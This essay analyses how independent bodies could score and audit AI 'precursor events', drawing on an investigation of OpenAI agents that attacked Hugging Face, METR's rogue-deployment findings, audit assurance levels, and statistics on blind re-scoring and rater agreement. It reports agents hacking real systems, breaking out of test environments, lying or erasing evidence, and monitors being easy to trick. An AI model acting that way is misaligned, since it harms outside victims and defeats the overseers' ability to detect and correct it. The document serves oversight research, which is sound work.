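Readers on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, raised many of these problems when discussing the copy of the report posted there, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One thought the team was far too small and the questions much too narrow, and objected that the investigation relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. Another argued that the report shouldn't be called independent when OpenAI could cut text from it and refuse to invite the investigators back. That reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has after a plane crash.

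A third objection was that the investigators should have insisted on seeing how the agents first began to cooperate, and should have withdrawn publicly if OpenAI refused. Someone, apparently one of the investigators, replied briefly that the root causes of the behaviour were outside the agreed scope. This is accurate but doesn't answer the objection that they should not have agreed to that scope.

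Other readers defended the arrangement. One noted that OpenAI had let the team return twice when its data proved inadequate, and another thought the result was much better than having only OpenAI's account. They have a point, because without the investigators the public would know much less about why the agents attacked. The investigators could have protested more strongly by withdrawing, but then OpenAI's report would have been the only one from inside the company.

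The critics are right, though, that the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates, supplied the records and could edit the result. The report includes facts that embarrass OpenAI and states its limits at length, so it is good evidence about what it covers but poor evidence about what it leaves out. A commentator in *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public knows of OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents happened to hit another company. That may be too strong, since OpenAI might have disclosed them anyway, but an attack that stayed inside OpenAI would have had no outside victim to report it.

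### METR's proposal for serious incidents

Shortly before the investigation began, METR proposed a general procedure for such cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

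A full investigation would establish what the agents did and why, and whether they might have done worse. It would then trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with those causes. METR's own experience at OpenAI fell well short of this:

| | What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Outsiders can run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
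| Records | Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the event | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training data | Outsiders can search it for similar behaviour | The origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Time | Weeks or months, with a narrower first report if needed | Six days on site |

METR allows for narrow first investigations because the public may need basic facts quickly, and the OpenAI investigation fits that description. A fuller investigation could still follow if OpenAI has kept the model and the records.

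The proposal also needs a way to decide which incidents are the most serious. If developers pick them from their own logs, outsiders will never see an incident the developers score too low. METR could fix this by asking developers to show an outside body the whole log. That body could choose the most serious cases and add a few at random from the rest, which would also show how often developers underrate their own events.

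### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tested whether several developers would give the same outside evaluator access. In early 2026 it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, published that May. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", running without the company's knowledge or control.

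80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) summarises METR's finding that models at all four companies in its tests had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but were still too bad at some important steps to do meaningful damage. METR planned a second round of tests within months, which was wise because models were improving quickly.

Part of the evidence came from David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses that a model could exploit. He found that agents had very broad permissions, that some computing jobs ran outside the company's monitoring, and that the monitors were easy to trick. A scorer needs this information to judge closeness. If an agent at Anthropic misbehaved and a monitor caught it, a scorer who had read Rein's findings would give that monitor less credit than one who had read only Anthropic's incident log.

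As part of its work on the report, METR also graded the 44 agent incidents mentioned earlier for overreach and deceptiveness. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines overreach as how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a test environment. Deceptiveness is what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying or erasing evidence. These grades show that an outside body can apply the same measures to incidents from several companies. But they describe the agent's conduct, so a scorer would still have to work out which other safeguards remained and how much harm could have followed.

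Four large developers cooperated, which suggests that access by agreement can work when no single event is at issue. It's less clear whether that access would continue after a run of bad scores, since a developer could decline to take part in the next round.

### Levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and many colleagues propose a more formal kind of outside scrutiny. Independent auditors would use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims. They would examine the whole company, including its unreleased models and how it makes decisions about safety. Some contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, so the group has some stake in the proposal.

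The proposal has four assurance levels, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Usually a few weeks testing one system, with a little internal information | The tests found no sign of a certain dangerous ability | Gaps between policy and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
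| 2. Moderate | Months, with internal documents, sample logs, past incidents and staff interviews | The company's own tests give the results it claimed, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples, hidden systems and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years, with full access and the right to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
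| 4. Very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with surprise inspections | The company is keeping to its commitments, even if it is trying to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought auditors could already reach the first level and could reach the second by early to mid-2026 with some investment. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain.

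These levels, which rate audits, also suggest what an auditor could say about precursor events. An auditor at the first level would mostly have to accept the developer's account of an event. At the second, the auditor could use the logs and interviews to re-score events the developer had already found. An auditor would need to reach the third level to say with much confidence that the developer's list of events was nearly complete, and nobody is ready to carry out an audit at that level.

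The investigation at OpenAI does not fit neatly into any level. The investigators saw raw transcripts and interviewed staff, which resembles the second level, but they had less time than even a first-level audit normally allows. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million a year at higher levels. The investigators used about $400,000 in model credits alone to study part of one event. Most events would be much simpler, but an auditor who had to score dozens a year would need a quick method for the minor ones.

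#### Rules on independence

The proposal bars lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and asks everyone else on the team to disclose any they own. Audit firms should not depend too heavily on one client. Other industries may consider a firm too dependent when one client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt such a limit would work in a field with so few large developers. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

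An auditor's pay should never depend on the result. Auditors may still want repeat business, so Brundage and colleagues want the field to make progress by the end of 2026 towards payment methods that do not rely on the audited company. At the third level, they would require someone other than that company to pay. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal.

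METR already meets the rule on payment, apart from the free credits, but not every other part of the plan. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions, whereas OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, which could withdraw accreditation from one that was careless or lenient, but nobody had that role at OpenAI.

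The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to solve. METR was also the likely reviewer of the incidents at Anthropic and AISI. It may well be the best choice in each case, but if most scores come from one non-profit, any mistake in its method affects all of those scores in the same way.

### Outsiders who run the test

An outside evaluator can also be part of the event. In 2026, models from Meta and Google entered other companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta acknowledged that its models had hacked real systems in tests before release. Anthropic's three incidents involved a misunderstanding between the company and the contractor that supplied its tests.

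A contractor that runs a test may control the network, the instructions and the monitoring. If an agent reaches a real company, the contractor's own mistake may be the cause, which gives it the same kind of stake that the FAA had in its helicopter route. It may also want to keep the developer as a client. Both motives could lead it to prefer a low score, or to blame the model for a fault in the set-up.

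The contractor still has to take part, because it may have the only complete record of what the agent could reach. It could report the event and explain the test set-up while someone else scores the event. Pilots and operators similarly supply evidence to the UK Airprox Board but have no say in the rating. For AI events, anyone who designed, ran or monitored the test, including a government institute, should be able to give evidence but not decide the score.

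### Audit laws, the accord and embedded evaluators

Some of this scrutiny could eventually become mandatory. Illinois has taken up AI audits in SB 315, and California has done so through a registry of auditors. A registry can help keep out unqualified auditors, but its effect on bias depends on who chooses the auditor. If the developer chooses, auditors on the list still have to compete for the developer's business.

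The main federal step has been a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

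An external auditor under the accord could check whether a company scores its events consistently, but only if the company shares its incident log. If a company turned the auditor away, the auditor could not enforce the accord in court. The accord will have the same problem as a registry if each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

The pledges on embedded evaluators go further in one respect, because they would put outsiders inside a developer before anything goes wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this on 12 September and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment, as reported in ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). The companies made these promises themselves, so they could also withdraw them.

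Rein's work at Anthropic, months before the pledge, suggests that even one embedded evaluator can find weaknesses that outsiders would not see. A developer and its evaluators would need to agree on fixed terms, so that evaluators don't grow too friendly with the staff, and on who could end a placement early. It would help if an outside fund paid the evaluators and they could publish their scores without the developer's permission.

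The biggest advantage of embedding evaluators is timing. The investigators at OpenAI arrived more than two weeks after the attack and worked from records that OpenAI selected. An embedded evaluator could have seen the 27 June alert when the staff did, and recorded a score before hearing that the staff planned to let the test continue.

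## When would scores be good enough to test a developer's safety culture?

A test of safety culture compares a direct assessment of the culture, such as a staff survey, with the developer's record of precursor events. If the survey suggests that staff at one developer take danger more seriously than staff at another, the first developer should have fewer or milder events for the same amount of work. If it doesn't, the survey may overrate the first developer's culture, the event scores may be wrong, or culture may matter less than people think.

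*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes a test of this kind in nuclear power. The test used a survey of 2,876 workers at 63 American nuclear sites, nearly all of those in operation. It compared each site's average answers with its record of emergency shutdowns, inspection findings, human errors and other measures in the year of the survey and the year after.

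A correlation of 0 means two measures have no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Of the 22 correlations with the overall culture score, 13 were statistically significant. Sites with better culture scores had better records on those 13 measures, but the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.45 in size. Squaring them shows that the culture score shared about 7% to 20% of its variation with each measure. The culture score had no significant relationship with workers' injuries in either year.

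This modestly supports the idea that safety culture is reflected in events. The data were good because a site cannot easily hide an emergency shutdown from the regulator and every site used the same definitions.

### What a test of AI developers would need

A similar test of AI developers has five requirements:

- someone finds the events whether or not the developer's staff want to report them
- every developer's events go through the same scale
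- different scorers give the same event much the same score
- whoever runs the test knows which developer each event belongs to
- there are enough events, and enough developers, to tell a real difference from chance.

Willingness to report events is part of a developer's safety culture. *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement* (Probst, 2015) surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organisations. It found that how supervisors enforced safety predicted employees' under-reporting of accidents more consistently than the organisation's overall safety climate did. A count of voluntary reports therefore depends on both how many events happened and whether people felt able to report them, so a high count can be a good or a bad sign.

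AI developers do not yet meet the second requirement, even where they measure similar things. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude. Gomez and colleagues point out that these measures overlap but are not the same, so nobody can compare or add up the two companies' figures. They note that banks had to agree on categories of risk event before anyone could monitor losses in this way.

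A shared scale also needs rules for common cases. Under the *RIAT Guidance* from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, three organisations each have one vote on how serious a runway incursion was. An incursion that involves only one aircraft, vehicle or pedestrian gets a default rating, so the voters don't have to argue about it each time. An AI scale could have a default rating for cases where an agent reaches an outside address but does nothing there.

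### Scores that are good enough for learning

Scores can fail these requirements and still help people learn. An engineer who wants to prevent the next escape needs a good account of what went wrong and a rough idea of which events to look at first. If every score is one grade too low, the worst events are still at the top of the list. The engineer has little need to know which developer had the event, or whether the list is complete. The United crew's report of their near miss outside Washington had no score, but could have saved TWA Flight 514 if it had reached the right people.

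The early nuclear programme scored events using generic models, which Sattison explains were adequate for estimating the risk from the whole industry. But using them to rank individual plants would have meant judging the plants partly on equipment they didn't have.

Comparisons between developers are much more sensitive to scoring errors, because an error that is larger for one developer than for another can reverse their ranking. An error that affects all developers equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

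### Two developers, with invented numbers

Take an invented case in which two developers score their own events from 0 (trivial) to 5 (almost a catastrophe). Careful scorers with no stake would give A's events an average of 1.5 and B's an average of 2.0, so B's events are worse. Both developers are a little too kind to themselves, but B is much kinder:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
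| Average from careful scorers | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Average amount of under-scoring | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Published average | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Anyone who reads only the published averages will conclude that B is safer. If B's staff survey results are also too favorable, they will match the scores, and the test will appear to confirm that B has a good safety culture.

Blind re-scoring can expose the problem. An outside body draws 20 of each developer's events at random and gives the evidence to scorers who have not seen the first scores. For each event, it subtracts the first score from the second. These differences will vary from event to event, because even honest scorers disagree. Suppose their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, is 1.0. The uncertainty in the average difference, called the standard error, is then:

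standard error = 1.0 / √20 ≈ 0.22

A result more than about two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be chance. B's gap of 0.8 is more than three and a half standard errors from zero, so the outside body would probably detect it. A's gap of 0.1 is less than half a standard error from zero, so the outside body could not distinguish A's scoring from perfectly honest scoring. It would need to re-score nearly 800 events to have a good chance of detecting a gap that small. Missing the gap hardly matters here, because an error of 0.1 would not have changed the ranking.

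Twenty events are enough to show that B scores too leniently, but not that B's events are worse. Adding the measured gaps back to the published averages gives 1.5 and 2.0 again, a difference of 0.5. But each correction has a standard error of 0.22, so the difference has a standard error of about 0.32. The difference is only 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The outside body would need to re-score about 63 events from each developer to have a four-in-five chance of confirming a difference of that size.

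Averages have two other weaknesses. Averaging assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is equal to the step from 4 to 5, which nobody has shown for any AI scale. A developer can also lower its average by adding trivial events. If B had 20 events with an average of 2.0 and added ten trivial ones scored 0, its average would fall to 1.3 without anything becoming safer. It would be better to also publish the number of events at each grade and the amount of work the developer's agents did.

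#### Keeping the second scorers blind

Hospital researchers have used a good procedure for grading what might have happened. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior specialists from three other hospitals graded errors in prescriptions for feeding sick children through a vein. They did not know who the patients were or what had happened to them. They assumed each error had reached the child and judged how much harm it could have done. If at least two specialists chose the same grade, that grade stood. Otherwise the researchers left the error out of the main analysis and discussed it separately.

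AI scorers could grade severity in the same way. To grade closeness, they would also need to know which safeguard stopped the event, but not whether the event embarrassed the company or delayed a release.

It would be harder to hide the developer's identity from scorers. A scorer who follows the news would recognise the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal from one sentence, and may already have an opinion about it. The sample for blind re-scoring should therefore consist mostly of events that never reached the press. The developer also shouldn't write the summaries that scorers read, because leaving out a failed safeguard will lower the second score as well as the first.

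### Why the sample has to come from raw logs

Suppose a third developer, C, leaves its worst events off its list and scores the rest honestly. If the outside body blindly re-scored 20 events from that list, it would find no gap, and C would look like the most trustworthy of the three. The outside body has to draw its sample from the developer's raw logs to catch this.

American hospitals provide evidence of how much such lists can miss. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified patients who had been harmed in hospital, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded those events. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* reports that the hospitals returned surveys about 266 events. Of those, 49% were not in the hospitals' systems, and it was unclear whether another 16% were.

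Hospital staff may not have concealed most of the events they failed to record. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, staff often did not think of the event as harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice, because their hospitals defined harm narrowly. An AI developer that defines incidents narrowly could likewise fail to record half of its events without anyone lying.

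Hospitals also fail to report some of the events they record. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of their recorded events, and they reported five. The sample is tiny, but a regulator who relied on those reports would have missed most of the events it was entitled to see.

Drawing runs from the logs entirely at random would not work either, because serious events are too rare. A random sample of 20 test runs from those that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026 would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a break-in.

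Health officials in Oregon solved a similar problem. State law requires hospitals to report bloodstream infections that patients catch through a tube in a large vein. *Statewide Validation of Hospital-Reported Central Line–Associated Bloodstream Infections*, by Oh, Cunningham and colleagues, checked the reports of 44 hospitals. It covered the infections on record and a systematic sample of 741 other intensive-care patients with bacteria in their blood. Outside reviewers judged the cases from the medical records in a blinded comparison with the hospitals' judgements, and a group then resolved the disagreements.

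The blood test made this possible because it picks out patients who might have the infection, whether or not the hospital thought the case worth reporting. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a marker that software can find in the logs, such as contact with an outside address, use of a password nobody had given the agent, or an attempt to switch off a monitor. The outside body would choose the markers, collect every run that has one, and draw its sample from those runs. Some would be harmless, just as some patients with bacteria in their blood do not have the infection in question.

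Markers will miss kinds of events that nobody has thought of. They also work only if the developer keeps complete logs, so an unexplained gap should count against the developer.

### How far trained scorers agree

If two disinterested scorers often disagree about the same event, a difference between a developer and an outsider means little. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

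κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, two scorers grade the same 100 events, and each calls 90 minor and 10 serious. They would agree on about 82 by chance. If they agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Although they agree on 84% of the events, only two of the ten that each called serious are the same.

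Experts can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, trained family doctors to look for avoidable harm in prisoners' medical records. When two doctors read the same record, they agreed 92.9% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. Kappa between the doctors and the study's own specialists was higher, at 0.37. Only about 3.5% of the records contained avoidable harm, so most of the agreement was on records without any.

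Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh in such lopsided cases, and use alternatives such as Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. The choice can reverse a conclusion. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged comments that human reviewers had made on research papers:

| What the scientists judged | Simple agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
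|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the comment was correct | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| How significant it was | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The scientists' agreement was higher for significance than for correctness when measured by kappa, but much higher for correctness when measured by AC1. Grades for precursor events are probably lopsided too, since most events are minor. But the few serious ones matter most, so a low kappa would be a useful warning even if AC1 was high. A scoring body should publish how often each pair of grades occurred, so that readers can calculate either figure.

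#### Sorting is easier than grading

People seem to agree more about what kind of event occurred than about how bad it was. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of AI services into four types of root cause. They tested a draft rulebook on some incidents and revised it before sorting the rest. When they re-labelled 31 incidents as a check, agreement (kappa) was 0.89.

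Raters find it harder to agree on severity. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five people rated answers from Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.58 when they only had to say whether an answer was sycophantic, but 0.21 when they used a scale from 1 to 5. The study was small and the raters were not independent of its author, so the exact figures may not be reliable. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Korean nurses who graded harm to patients also scored 0.21, on a version of kappa for more than two raters. The researchers blame a lack of training.

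A scale with only two grades might therefore be more reliable, but it would need many more events to distinguish A from B in the invented example.

Better instructions can improve agreement between raters without making the scale cruder. In *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale*, raters graded medical complications in newborn babies. Their agreement was 0.69 on a related statistic, also with a maximum of 1, and 0.80 for the complications that had their own written criteria. An AI scale could similarly define a 2 and a 3 for an escape from a test, a stolen password or a deleted log.

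Aviation research is less reassuring. Two studies tested a system for classifying the human causes of accidents and incidents. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, recruited 125 safety professionals and found the system reliable, though training affected the result. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, military air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists used it on incidents from a small organisation, and neither group reached much consensus. According to the second study, high-hazard industries rarely test or publish the reliability of their coding.

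Most of this evidence is about causes, or about harm that had already happened. In *Getting the whole story*, two researchers independently graded harm in patients' complaints. Their kappa, which counted small disagreements as less serious than large ones, was a respectable 0.63. But they recorded every near miss as "no harm", so they never had to judge how bad it could have been. A precursor scorer has to make that judgement. The two reviewers in *Scheming in the wild*, who reached 0.70 on 52 posts, had a more similar task, but they scored what users had posted rather than a developer's logs.

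Small samples make kappa uncertain. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking of 17 security risks with a ranking drawn from recorded incidents. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree no more than expected by chance.

A test of safety culture can still work when scorers disagree. Their errors mostly cancel out over many events if some scores are too high and others too low, but not if the errors all go in one direction. Before judging any developer, the outside body should have two of its own scorers grade the same events separately, to measure how much disagreement is normal among people with nothing to gain.

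### With six developers, almost nothing is significant

Even perfect scores would leave a shortage of companies. Suppose an outside body measures the safety culture of six developers and works out the correlation with their precursor scores. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. For n organisations, the correlation has to exceed:

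r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

Here t comes from a standard table and is 2.78 for six organisations, which gives 0.81. The threshold falls quickly as the number of organisations rises:

| Organisations | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 6 AI developers | 0.81 |
| 13 offshore installations | 0.55 |
| 63 nuclear sites | 0.25 |

The middle row also corresponds to a real case, which Morrow and colleagues describe. An earlier study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations found a relationship between safety climate and accidents in the expected direction, but it was not significant.

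None of the nuclear correlations for overall culture was close to 0.81. If the true correlation for AI developers were 0.4, which would be near the top of the nuclear range, a study of six developers would find a significant result only about one time in ten. The study would need nearly 50 developers to have a four-in-five chance of finding one. Failing to find a relationship among six developers would therefore be almost no evidence that culture doesn't matter.

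A significant result would also need careful interpretation, because one unusual company could produce it. In 2010 the average nuclear site was the subject of six safety allegations to the regulator, but one site had 66. An outlier like that has less influence in a sample of 63 sites than in a sample of six companies, where it could decide the whole result.

Collecting scores for more years would make each developer's average more precise, but the sample would still be only six companies. Ten years of data on one company are not ten independent cases, because much of its culture carries over from year to year.

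It would be more promising to compare teams within each developer. A company with 40 teams that run agents could have 40 survey results and 40 sets of events. If the teams whose staff say they can't raise concerns also have the worst events, that would be fair evidence that the survey measures something real. The comparison would have to account for some teams doing more dangerous work, since a team that tests hacking will have more alarming logs than one that tests translation.

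An outside body could also follow one developer over time, using the same scale and markers. For example, it could check whether events became milder after the developer gave its safety staff the power to stop a test. The results couldn't be used to rank the six developers, but they might show whether one of them is improving.

### Confidentiality and named developers

Reporting systems such as the UK Airprox Board's remove company names to encourage candour, but without those names nobody can use the reports to judge a particular company's safety culture.

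One remedy is a trusted body that holds the names and publishes only results. The UK Airprox Board's permanent staff, for example, must know who was involved in each event because they send those people draft reports, but the voting members don't know. Morrow and colleagues went further by matching each nuclear site's survey with the regulator's data on the same site, then publishing the correlations without naming any site. Morrow and Barnes worked for the regulator, and Koves worked for the industry's own safety institute.

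That arrangement can show whether better cultures generally go with better records, but the public cannot use it to find out which plants have poor cultures. The nuclear regulator can accept this limit because it knows the plants' names and can act on them. A body that held AI developers' names could not act on them if it had no power over the developers and could not share the names with anyone who did.

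Anonymity is also much weaker among six companies than among 63. If a table showed that "Developer 4" had an agent that took over a German wiki, readers who follow the subject would know which company it was. Even without descriptions, the number of events could identify a developer that had already published its own count. The trusted body would have to leave out so much detail that readers could not check its work.

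A trusted body could keep the names of individual staff permanently confidential while naming the developers they work for. Engineers who report mistakes have good reason to want anonymity, and the test requires identifying only the company. Each year, the body could publish a few figures for each developer: how many events it found in the logs, how many of those the developer had listed, and the average gap between first and second scores, with its margin of error.

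Publishing figures under the developer's name would still reduce candour somewhat, because managers might discourage staff from writing things down. The damage should be limited if the events come from logs that the developer must keep anyway, because the figures would not depend on anyone's willingness to report. But staff know things that no log contains, such as which alarms go off so often that everyone ignores them. They could report these through a separate confidential channel, and their reports would never count in the developer's published figures. Staff would have to trust that the reports were kept separate, and one leak could destroy trust that had taken years to build.

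### What a gap between the two scores can mean

In the invented example, B scored its events 0.8 lower than outsiders did. That gap might itself be a measure of safety culture, since a company that habitually plays down danger is showing how it behaves when safety competes with other goals. Scoring more leniently would also improve B's scores but not the gap.

But a gap can have innocent causes. State health departments have repeatedly checked hospitals' infection reports, and *State health department validations of central line–associated bloodstream infection events* (Bagchi, Watkins and colleagues, 2018) lists the reasons for the errors. Hospitals misapplied the official definitions, missed cases, or used a doctor's clinical judgement where the rules called for a different one. Better training might fix most of these errors.

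B's staff may also know more than the outsiders. If they have tested a safeguard 200 times and the outsiders have only read about it, B's lower score could be more accurate. Or the evidence may have changed between the two scores. The NRC's estimate for the first Sequoyah reactor fell from 27 to 12 in a million as its analysts learned more, which is no reason to think the first figure reflected a bad culture. Finally, outsiders can be too harsh, particularly if they expect more criticism for missing a danger than for exaggerating one.

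Having B's staff score some of A's events as well as their own could separate these explanations. If they score both sets 0.8 below the outsiders, they probably read the scale differently, and the remedy is training. If they match the outsiders on A's events and are lenient only about their own, a different reading of the scale doesn't explain the gap. They might still know their own safeguards better than the outsiders do, so the outside body should ask for the test results behind each low score. If a gap remains after that, self-protection is a much more likely explanation.

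The pattern of the gap also helps, because ignorance of the rules should affect scores for all kinds of event, whereas pressure from managers should be strongest where a high score would hurt the developer most. Poor training is an unlikely explanation if B scores minor events accurately but is lenient about those that could delay a release, or if its scores bunch just below the level that triggers a delay.

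A large gap is stronger evidence of a bad culture than a small gap is of a good one. Once B knows that outsiders will check its scores, it can hire careful scorers and close the gap without changing anything else. It can also score an event correctly and then do too little about it, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. So the outside body would have to follow the highest-scoring events for some months to see whether B stopped the tests, repaired the safeguards or carried on as before.
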